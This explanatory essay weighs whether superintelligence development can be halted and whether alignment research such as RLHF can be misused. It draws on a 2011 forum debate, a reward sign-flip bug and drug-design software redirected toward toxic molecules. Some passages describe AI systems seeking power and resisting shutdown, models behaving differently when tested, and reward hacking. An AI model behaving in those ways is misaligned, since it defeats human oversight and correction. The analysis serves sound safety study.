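# Can a campaign stop the development of superintelligence, and can work on Friendly AI be misused?

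## The two questions and the background they need

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. Since at least 2001, some researchers have warned that such a system could escape human control and even cause human extinction. People who take the warning seriously can research how to build a safe superintelligence, campaign to stop anyone from building one, or do both.

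Some who prefer the campaign also distrust the research. They argue that anyone who learns to make a superintelligence friendly has learned how to give it a goal and make it keep that goal, and that a company, a government or a criminal group could use the same skill for its own ends. The two questions are therefore whether anyone can stop the development of superintelligence and whether research on making it safe helps people with harmful aims. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. If a ban is hopeless and the research is dangerous, neither is a good use of a worried donor's money. If a ban is feasible and the research is harmless, the donor might fund both. The case for funding only the campaign is strongest for someone who thinks a ban is feasible and the research is dangerous.

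### Superintelligence and Friendly AI

The wording of the definition of superintelligence matters once somebody tries to write it into law. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 call for a ban by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In its press release for the statement, the institute wrote "most cognitive tasks", which is a lower bar because a machine could beat everyone at most tasks and still fail at many others. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, uses this definition. But in *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use "AGI" to mean superintelligence,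 a machine much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work.

Friendly AI is the older name, from around 2001, for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans, however far beyond the human level they might go. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book. Its list of policies marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs. A quarter of a century later, MIRI staff are drafting a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

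Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the Friendly thing even if one of its programmers had got it wrong, and that a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them had. Such a machine could not work for a gang of criminals, because then it would not be Friendly. The worry about misuse must therefore be about what researchers learn while trying to build it: how to give a machine a goal, check that it has that goal, and stop it from drifting. The argument is that none of this knowledge is specific to good goals.

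### Aligned with whom?

Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, a less demanding idea than Friendly AI, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares A to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant goes out to buy apples because they think H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, the assistant is mistaken but aligned, because the definition concerns motives rather than knowledge or skill. Christiano treats the question of which things are worth doing as a separate problem. The definition also doesn't restrict who H is, so an AI that tries hard to help a swindler with a swindle is aligned with the swindler.

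Other writers use the word more broadly, for AI that serves the values of a community or of humanity as a whole, and confusing the two senses causes a good deal of misunderstanding. A better choice of target might close the gap between serving someone and being good, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, examined six candidates. An AI that follows instructions to the letter can give people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. (An agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.) An AI that follows intentions avoids this problem, but people sometimes intend harm. The preferences that people reveal by their behaviour include malicious ones. So might the preferences they would have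 if rational and fully informed, because, as Gabriel notes with Hume, reason and information are compatible with any end. An AI that promoted its user's objective interests would at least not help users to hurt themselves, but theft can be in a person's interest. The sixth target, moral values, takes the claims of other people into account as a matter of course, but somebody has to choose the values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to concentrate on a single human operator, which is the arrangement a would-be misuser needs.

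The misuse argument depends on what Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. If that is true, the technique is neutral. Gabriel has doubts. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, the system receives a numerical reward and learns to make the total as large as it can. This fits more easily with a morality that maximises something, such as happiness, than with one based on rights nobody may override, so the methods may not be perfectly neutral. But this bias should not much reassure anyone worried about misuse, since a goal like "make this firm as much money as possible" suits a maximising method better than "respect everyone's rights" does.

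Knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both good and harmful ends. For example, a student who learns in a locksmith's class to open a jammed front door without the key can use the same skill to open a neighbour's door. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods are already dual-use. A developer who can train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can use the same methods to train it to withhold historical facts or political opinions. They still want alignment research to continue because they think it is necessary to prevent serious harm.

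### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control is harm from an AI that pursues goals nobody intended and that people can no longer correct. Misuse is harm from an AI that carries out the wishes of a person or group with harmful aims.

Training can give an AI a goal that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The argument that an unintended goal, harmless in a game, would be dangerous in a superintelligence rests on instrumental convergence. This is the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. People who might switch the system off would then be obstacles to its goal. *Superintelligence and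 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this could go badly even if the system is not hostile to humans.

One objection to the argument, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take from the philosopher Sharadin, is that extreme power rarely serves a goal better than moderate power does, and that seizing it has drawbacks. They answer that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior machine, and that extreme power does better serve open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure" with no limit of time or place. Still, they claim only that the argument is credible, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

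Misuse has nearly the opposite requirements. Someone who wants to use an AI to set up a dictatorship needs one that reliably does what he wants, so a misuse catastrophe seems to depend on alignment that works well enough. Alignment that prevents loss of control would then give the misuser the reliable AI he needs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard this as a trade-off that varies with the circumstances rather than an inescapable dilemma. They think some approaches to alignment need not, in principle, raise the risk of misuse, though many current techniques plausibly do. The two dangers also overlap a little, since a person might deliberately instruct an AI to escape human control. That person would need far less control over the AI than the dictator does.

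At least one developer has acknowledged both dangers in writing. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a passage on catastrophes from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. The passage lists among the worst catastrophes a global takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's and a takeover by a group of humans, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself".

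### How developers make a frontier model

Whether a ban could work depends on what there is to ban. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Making one takes data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the calculation that specialised chips perform, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they use this data to train a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. When the model makes errors on the examples, the training software adjusts the weights to reduce them. It does this over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't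 yet been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and using reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as the right answer to a sum. Much of the practical work of aligning today's models happens at this stage.

Nobody writes a model's goals as code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, that a modern model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that no one can adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers can only train the model and then test it.

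A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, which few organisations can afford. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. The other centre of frontier development is China, home of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

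A government looking for something to forbid would probably start with chips, because they are expensive, their supply chain is concentrated, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. These facts motivate proposals for a training threshold, an amount of compute above which the law would forbid a training run or require a report of it. They also motivate interest in verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Algorithms are harder to police because they are ideas that people carry in their heads. The size of a training run is also a weaker guide to a model's capabilities than it once was. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while in use. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute over time. Developers can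 also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one of its models this way for about $10,000. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it spreads capabilities that frontier models already have.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models, alter it and run it unobserved. Its safeguards are much easier to train away than a closed model's, and the developer cannot recall it. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the measure. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability, and its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four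 to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests understate the gap. If the pattern holds, any of these estimates implies that anyone with the hardware will be able to do in about a year what only a few companies can do today. A ban on building stronger models would not remove the copies that people already have.

None of these systems is a superintelligence, but the list of things they cannot do quickly becomes outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, still listed independent multi-day projects and mathematics that needs novel insight. As of December 2026, AI has solved long-open problems in mathematics and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had used published security fixes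 for the Firefox browser that had not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Frontier models can frequently tell a test from real use and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### Prohibition and pause

A pause stops work for a limited time, while a prohibition forbids building a kind of system until stated conditions hold, or for good. The Future of Life Institute has asked for both. Its 2023 open letter called for a pause in training, for what the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, described as "a clear time frame". Its 2025 statement calls for a prohibition, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers will keep the work safe and under control, and the public is strongly in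 favour. A pause ends on its set date unless somebody renews it, but those who want to build must show that the conditions hold before a conditional prohibition is lifted.

The safety condition is a problem for anyone who supports the prohibition but distrusts the research. Scientists are unlikely to agree that superintelligence is safe to build unless somebody has worked out how to build it safely. Either that research continues during the prohibition, with any potential for misuse it carries, or the prohibition is in practice permanent.

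## A donor's refusal in 2011 and the replies to it

On 14 July 2011, a user called dripgrind explained why he would not donate to SIAI any time soon. He was posting on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI where many of the institute's supporters wrote. He titled the post *My true rejection* (2011), forum slang for the objection that actually decides someone's mind, rather than the first one they think of. Readers gave it a score of minus 29 and left 45 comments. Several of the replies were better than the post, and two that were meant to defend SIAI give the main reason to fear that somebody could misuse its research.

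### The argument

Dripgrind granted SIAI the assumption that a small group could build a superhuman AI that makes people in general happier. It would use something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what such a machine should aim at. An archived encyclopedia article, *Friendly artificial intelligence*, describes CEV as what people would collectively choose if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they would like to be. Programmers would build a first AI to study human nature and work out what kind of AI humanity would want, instead of writing the answer themselves.

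His argument then runs as follows:

1. Working out what all of humanity would want is hard. An AI that maximises something simple, such as the share price of IBM, must be much easier to make.
2. Some research team will therefore be able to launch an AI that serves its employer's share price, or the team's own wealth, long before anyone can launch a Friendly one.
3. Nobody will stop that team. Executives who could raise shareholder value this way would probably break the law if they declined.
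4. So anyone who thinks superhuman AI is possible should lobby against AI research by every group that isn't wholly committed to Friendly AI. This matters as much as design does.
5. SIAI worked only on design, so it would get no money from him.

The post also raised the idea of violence against researchers. Commenters rejected it, and dripgrind withdrew it and instead proposed tracking AI projects and lobbying to get the dangerous ones defunded.

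The donor objected to the balance of SIAI's work, and he might have given money to an institute that did both jobs. He did not call research on Friendly AI dangerous anywhere in the post.

The legal claim is too strong. American courts generally leave directors wide discretion over how to run a company, and a board that declined to launch a dangerous machine would have a good defence. But dripgrind's argument doesn't depend on the law if competition pushes executives the same way. He cited News International, a British newspaper publisher then in a phone-hacking scandal, as a company that had chased short-term profit against its own long-term interest.

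### Could IBM have its share price?

One commenter argued that a superintelligence with the goal of maximising IBM's share price would probably hack the stock exchange rather than invent brilliant products. It would make the exchange's computers read IBM's price from a number in the AI's memory, then turn the universe into computing hardware to store the largest number possible. To get an AI that raised the price in a way IBM's chief executive would approve of, the company would have to solve the whole problem of Friendly AI and finish by "changing a couple of lines of code".

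Dripgrind had conflated two kinds of machine. A machine that targets a share price may be relatively easy to build, but it is of no use to IBM. IBM's executives would find a machine that does what they mean very useful, but it is about as hard to build as a Friendly one. The instruction "make our shareholders rich" has the same problem that Yudkowsky had already described in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he wrote that an English sentence like "make people happy" cannot describe the values of a Friendly AI.

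Another reader thought it must be easier to please IBM's stockholders than to please everybody. Yvain, the pen name of the blogger Scott Alexander, disagreed. He thought most of the difficulty lay in defining "maximize utility" in a stable way, which the number of people hardly affects. If one person were much easier, he argued, you could get a rough Friendly AI by finding somebody very nice who wants the best for humanity and telling the machine to maximise that person's utility. A programmer compared the problem to a program from work that generated a web service for each of about 1,800 procedures in a database. Writing it would have taken the same effort for 500 procedures or 5,000.

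The database analogy leaves out conflicts between people. An AI for everyone must weigh one person's wishes against another's, which an AI for a single owner doesn't have to do. Yvain allowed that these conflicts raise serious problems of their own, though he didn't think they were most of the difficulty. So the selfish AI still looks somewhat easier to build than the Friendly one, but not by enough to arrive long before it. His example of the nice person also has the unwelcome implication that a builder who could make an AI serve somebody kind could make it serve somebody cruel with no extra work.

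The "couple of lines" claim was a guess about software that nobody had written. Today's models have no such lines, so a developer has to change a model's aims by further training. How much work that takes, compared with aligning the model in the first place, is an empirical question.

### Suicide first, abuse afterwards

Another commenter applied this point to dripgrind's timetable, arguing that programmers would be committing suicide "or worse" if they told a superintelligence to maximise their personal wealth before anyone had solved Friendliness. On this view, a selfish few could successfully abuse smarter-than-human AI only after somebody had solved that problem.

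This works as an answer to dripgrind. Until there is a solution, the team at IBM can launch a superintelligence that causes a catastrophe, but not one that serves them. He replied that a corporation in that position would neither understand nor heed the warning, which may be true. But then the danger is an accident, and outreach has some chance of preventing it, because nobody at IBM wants to die.

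dripgrind saw that solving the Friendly AI problem would change the danger, because a company could then build an AI that extrapolated the volition of only its programmers or shareholders. He wrote that this would not be suicide, but "it might be hell for the people whose interests aren't taken into account". The reply was that by then the company could build no faster than anyone else, so SIAI should launch a Friendly AI first and have it improve itself quickly enough to destroy any unfriendly rival. This plan rested on the hope that SIAI would finish first, but SIAI had no obvious way to build faster than IBM.

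In defending SIAI, the two commenters therefore concede the worry about dual use. If they were right, selfish builders who understand the problem of Friendly AI are deterred while it remains unsolved, because their machine would kill them too. A solution from SIAI would remove that deterrent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung made much the same argument fourteen years later, with more qualifications, when they described a trade-off between preventing loss of control and preventing misuse.

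How much this should trouble a donor depends on what would happen without the research. Yvain thought that a machine that faithfully served IBM's chief executive would be a net gain for humanity, compared with its prospects at the time. He argued that somebody with absolute power has little reason to be especially malevolent, and that there would be more than enough for everyone. He cited Fnargl, the blogger Mencius Moldbug's fictional alien, who is invulnerable, rules the Earth, cares only about gold, and governs sensibly because prosperous subjects produce more of it. But Fnargl treats people well because he needs their labour. The owner of a superintelligence would need nobody's labour, so people's treatment would depend on the owner's good nature.

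Still, Yvain's comparison holds for anyone who would rather live under IBM than die. A donor who refuses to fund Friendliness research because it could be misused has to believe either that rule by a company would be about as bad as extinction, or that without the research nobody will launch a superintelligence. The second belief assumes that a ban will work or that builders will be too frightened to go ahead.

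### Would builders be frightened?

One commenter expected researchers to solve Friendliness well before AI became a threat, which would put friendly and unfriendly projects on a roughly equal footing. Dripgrind doubted it. Even with the theory settled, Friendliness would take extra work to build, so in a race the version without it would be ready sooner. He gave the example of web browsers. The W3C had published web standards whose benefits were well known, but under commercial pressure companies shipped grossly non-compliant browsers for years. The reply was that anyone with a rigorous theory of Friendliness would know that leaving it out was suicide, and that nobody could plan to add it later, like an extra tag in a browser, because it has to run through every part of the system.

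A bad browser was a nuisance for web developers but did its maker little harm, whereas an unfriendly superintelligence would, according to SIAI, kill its maker along with everyone else. The browser is therefore a good guide only to how builders who don't accept SIAI's account will behave.

Some people knew the account well and didn't accept it. Ben Goertzel (2010), who was working on general AI himself, set out SIAI's reasoning in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. SIAI argued that an advanced AI built without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, and would probably end up with values that have no place for people. Goertzel agreed that this made sense given its premises, but he rejected them. It isn't obvious that more explanation would have changed his mind.

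Dripgrind expected trouble from people in large firms because he thought a corporate structure could make ordinary people behave as if they were selfish. He gave this reason after a commenter complained that he was treating AI researchers as "selfish mutants", when many might misunderstand the danger and be open to persuasion. He added that whistleblowers are rare. He wrote that he had once worked for a company whose medical software raised child mortality, according to an epidemiological study, and that the programmers joked about it. This anonymous anecdote is weak evidence, but the effect of corporate structure he describes is familiar.

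*Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*, another post on the forum, was more hopeful. It argued that anyone bright enough to solve the problems of AI would probably solve Friendliness along the way, or would at least listen if SIAI shouted loudly enough. It therefore favored working on Friendly AI over trying to stop other people from working on unfriendly AI. The one exception it allowed was that somebody might build an AI without any special insight, by running ready-made software with a lot of computing power and getting lucky. Frontier models are closer to this exception. Making one takes plenty of insight, though not necessarily into how to give a machine a goal, and also depends heavily on enormous amounts of compute.

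### Lobbying in 2011

One comment made two objections to lobbying. The first was that anything that makes powerful people take AI more seriously may also lead them to start serious AI projects. The second was that it is basically impossible to explain enough to politicians and the public for them to tell a plausible Friendly AI project from a hopeless one.

This objection was at odds with the mood of the forum, where, according to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), people commonly complained that governments neglected existential risk. But later events give it some support. The founders of OpenAI in 2015 and of Anthropic in 2021 worried about dangerous AI, and both groups responded by starting a company that builds AI, though neither company grew out of a campaign for regulation. The objection applies to any spreading of the warning, so it counts against SIAI's own outreach to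 researchers as much as against lobbying. It is also weaker now. When hardly any politician had heard of superintelligence, silence might have kept things that way, but recent campaigners are discussing an idea that is already publicly known.

The commenter's other objection, that SIAI was small and had no significant political connections, was true. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, published notes of its conversation with the institute that February. According to the notes, Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality and planned to attend a conference at Google, where he hoped to make contacts for a future Friendly AI team. Nothing in the notes resembles a lobbying operation. But a lack of resources is an odd objection to raise with a donor who is explaining why he won't provide any. If lobbying was worth doing and SIAI was bad at it, someone else should have done it.

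Someone in another thread that month gave a better reason for SIAI to stay out of politics. It is hard to campaign against AI while trying to build one. That, too, is an argument for giving the two jobs to different organisations.

One of dripgrind's suggestions, to watch the companies most likely to produce a general AI, attracted little interest. He pointed out that if such an AI needed a supercomputer, only a big company or an academic project could build it. Plans to monitor AI chips rest on the same observation.

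### Unfriendly "halfway on purpose"

Dripgrind's villains were executives who put shareholders first. *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, which was on the forum by May 2012, describes people who are harder to recognise. It begins with Yudkowsky's remark that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake". The post accepts this but argues that people can do a great deal of harm without destroying anything. If there is what Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect, in which the first AI past some threshold of intelligence can stop all the others, whoever controls that AI could use it for themselves at everyone else's expense while sincerely believing that they were helping humanity, which is what the title means by "halfway".

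The argument is that natural selection should favour people who behave well as long as others punish bad behaviour, and badly when they are sure of getting away with it. It gives them no reason to know beforehand that they would do this. So a builder's honest promise not to abuse unlimited power is worth very little, because the builder made it before having the power.

The post cites wartime atrocities, Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and the Stanford Prison Experiment as evidence. The prison experiment is weak evidence because later critics reported that the experimenters had coached the guards. A commenter recalled that a decent share of Milgram's subjects had refused to obey. Milgram's subjects and most soldiers also acted under somebody's authority, which the owner of the first superintelligence would not. The same commenter offered American politicians as a counterexample,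 saying few of them are corrupt. The post's author answered that the political system gives them reasons to behave less badly. This seems right, and it helps the post's case, since the owner of a superintelligence that had stopped all its rivals would be outside any such system.

Another commenter objected to the word "unfriendly", arguing that a group that steered a superintelligence to its own benefit would have built a Friendly AI, though one friendly to very few people. On this view, the post's question of whom an AI will benefit presupposes that somebody has learned how to make an AI benefit anyone at all, so selfish use again comes after the technical solution.

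According to the post, someone who misuses Friendly AI work need not be a criminal or even a cynic. Its author thought IBM, Google or the US Department of Defense more likely than SIAI to build superintelligence first, but included SIAI among the groups to worry about. The author also doubted that training programmers in rationality was nearly enough of a safeguard. Donors can't avoid the risk of misuse by giving only to people who mean well. In the discussion of *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a list of strategic questions for people worried about AI, a reader asked whether he could trust a few people with the power to shape the universe, and whether he could trust them enough to give them money. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran SIAI at the time, answered that being sure of a Friendly AI team's altruism was an open problem.

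A comment on the "halfway" post suggested one remedy, which was to fix the AI's goals before launch, while the builders were still ordinary people and others were watching them. The commenter acknowledged that this remedy was flawed because whoever writes the code alone already holds a good deal of power.

### Topics of no use to anyone else

Perhaps researchers could avoid the difficulty by choosing what to study. A commenter raised this idea in response to *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), which the computer engineer Wei Dai had posted the day before dripgrind's refusal. Wei Dai thought the chance of building a Friendly AI was low, even with unlimited money, and the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly one, or helping someone else build one, was high. He preferred to increase the number of geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, and to try to delay AI until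 that produced results. A commenter in the thread added that people working on Friendly AI would leak ideas and code to less careful builders unless their secrecy was nearly perfect.

The proposal was that they limit themselves to topics of no use to anyone building an unfriendly AI. Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, counted as "single use", as did metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophical problems are and how people solve them. Logical uncertainty counted as "dual use". It concerns how to assign probabilities to statements whose truth is already settled by logic but which nobody has had time to work out. For instance, the billionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it can sensibly give each digit from 0 to 9 a one in ten chance. A good theory of such reasoning would help any machine with limited computing time, whatever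 its goal. Decision theory also counted as dual use, but less so. The commenter predicted that if they studied these topics in secret, the results would leak out pretty quickly.

The distinction is plausible for these examples, at least if the worry is a careless builder, who wants a powerful machine soon and has no use for a theory of what "good" means. It is less clear that metaethics would be useless to a selfish builder, who wants a machine that serves him. A Friendly AI project needs metaethics partly to explain how to get from what people say they want to what they would want on reflection. An AI meant to extrapolate the volition of IBM's shareholders would need the same explanation.

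The larger difficulty is with the topics that the comment didn't list. Methods for giving a machine a goal, and for keeping that goal stable while the machine improves itself, are central to Friendly AI. A selfish builder lacks these same methods, so the rule would forbid work on them. Researchers who followed the rule might describe the right goal in great detail and never learn how to give it to a machine. One can separate safe topics from dangerous ones at the edge of the field, but the safe topics aren't enough to build a Friendly AI.

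In a passage that Wei Dai quoted in the thread, Yudkowsky argued that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help only in a small range of circumstances, and would be useless or harmful in a large one. Wei Dai replied that this depends on relative difficulty, though neither of them could measure it. He argued that if unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancing human intelligence, and Friendly AI is much harder, then trying to build a Friendly AI draws resources away from enhancement and makes an unfriendly AI more likely to come first.

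In 2012, *AI Risk and Opportunity* still listed as an open question which problems are safe to discuss. One respondent saw little advantage in restricting discussion of most of them, given what was already in print. The reader who had asked about trust also asked how he could be sure that SIAI wouldn't bring general AI sooner by solving problems that AI builders needed to solve. This speed-up effect is a worry even if every builder is honest. Nobody in these threads could point to a working safety method and show who had used it and for what purpose.

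## Learning from human feedback: a safety method with other uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on people's judgments of its output. Researchers who worried about losing control of AI did much of the early work, and companies later used the method to make chatbots that the public wanted. Closely related methods keep Chinese chatbots off subjects that their government dislikes. RLHF is the best documented case of alignment research being used for other purposes, and an accident in its history shows how small a change can turn the method to a harmful one.

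### How the method works

It is hard to write a formula for a cheerful story, but people know one when they read it. RLHF builds a formula out of their choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, a language model that their employer OpenAI had built. They went through three steps:

1. The model reads a passage from a book and writes four continuations. A paid rater picks the best one.
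2. The researchers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each continuation a score. A continuation that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be the rater's choice.
3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to write continuations that score well, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

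The quantity that training maximises in the third step is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model in training writes y with probability π(y|x), and the original model would have written it with probability ρ(y|x). When the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The penalty grows as the trained model comes to favour text that the original would seldom have written, and β sets its weight.

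The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from the original model's writing, so its scores are unreliable for very different text. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty in a test where an automatic measure of positive sentiment replaced the raters, the model produced text like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

A small invented example shows the balance. Suppose that a passage has only four possible continuations, and that β is 1.

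| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | After normal training | After the sign error described below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 0 | 21% | 23% |
| Cheerful | 15% | 3 | 79% | 0.2% |
| Nasty | 5% | −4 | 0.02% | 77% |
| Happy gibberish | 0.0001% | 5 | 0.004% | almost 0 |

Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best result that training can reach. It multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For the cheerful continuation this gives 0.15 × e³, or about 3.01. The plain one stays at 0.80 and the other two come to almost nothing, so the cheerful one gets 3.01 out of 3.81, which is 79%. The gibberish has the highest score, so without the penalty the model would write nothing else. With the penalty, the gibberish stays very rare because it starts at one in a million.

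The method worked well for cheerfulness. After only 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time. Summaries were more of a problem. With 60,000 comparisons, the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source text, and raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that hurried raters were mainly checking for copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. Anyone who used RLHF for a selfish purpose would have the same problem, because the model learns what raters reward, which may not be what its developers want.

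### A reward with the wrong sign

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They were asleep during the training run and noticed only when it had finished. Their instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

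The bug flipped the sign of R as a whole and also the sign of the penalty for drift within it. For the penalty the two errors cancelled out, and only the raters' score stayed reversed. The model was now maximising −r(x, y) minus the usual penalty, so it wrote what raters liked least among the things a fluent writer might plausibly say. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". If the bug had flipped only the sign of R as a whole, the penalty would have become a bonus for drift, and the model would have done best by writing the least likely text it could find, which in the invented example is the gibberish.

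The accident shows that the target can be changed without changing the rest of the training method. The penalty keeps the text fluent whatever the score rewards, and the training procedure raises the score whatever it measures. The 2011 commenter guessed that IBM could convert a finished Friendly AI by changing a couple of lines. A change of that size was enough in this case, but it was made to the training code rather than to a finished model.

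A reversal is also an unusually easy change. The raters, following a rule meant as a safeguard, had given explicit text the lowest ratings, so the reversal made explicit text the goal. Someone who wanted a different goal, such as stories that advertise a product, would have to collect new comparisons. That would not be hard, since 5,000 were enough for cheerfulness. The accident is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because this model wrote about a sentence at a time and nobody knows whether a developer could swap the goals of a far more capable system as easily.

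Ziegler and colleagues suggested a remedy from Toyota's factories, where a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop the line. A similar mechanism would have let any rater stop this run. It would help against accidents, but an employer who wanted the bad output would not give raters a way to stop it.

### The same reversal in drug design

In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, how somebody might misuse drug-discovery software. Its software proposes new molecules and normally gives lower scores to those that are likely to be toxic. Fabio Urbina, a scientist there, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, made it reward predicted toxicity instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced 40,000 candidates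 in under six hours. Urbina said that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". He and Ekins felt uneasy about having run the program at all and decided not to refine the results or test any of the molecules.

They concluded that people in their field should take misuse much more seriously. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, was less impressed. She pointed out that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, notes that the demonstration established how easily someone can redirect the search, but not whether any particular molecule would be as toxic as predicted.

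In the OpenAI accident, the danger came from general training machinery optimising for the wrong target. In the drug case, more of the danger came from the safety component, because software can avoid toxic molecules only if it can predict which molecules are toxic, and a poisoner can use the same predictions to find them. Any safety method that works by recognising something bad carries some of this risk.

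### A government's line and an owner's

Neither case involved anyone who meant harm. The clearest evidence of deliberate use comes from China, where rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". According to Ball and Hackemann, the internet regulator reportedly expects a company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model's answers are safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

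Outsiders can observe the results. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and other countries. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0 to 3%, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which is hard to explain by technology or markets alone.

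A high refusal rate could still mean that a model is cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this by repeating the same request and changing only the setting. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse help with a political activity set in China than with one set in a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors likewise tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring a crowd together. General caution would not produce this pattern, but the experiments cannot show which part of development did, so the share due to RLHF is unknown.

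Refusals are also easy to over-interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About (2025)* reports very high refusal rates for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, when users asked in Russian about political figures. But the refusals counted across the models in the study include some answers saying only that the model had no information about the person.

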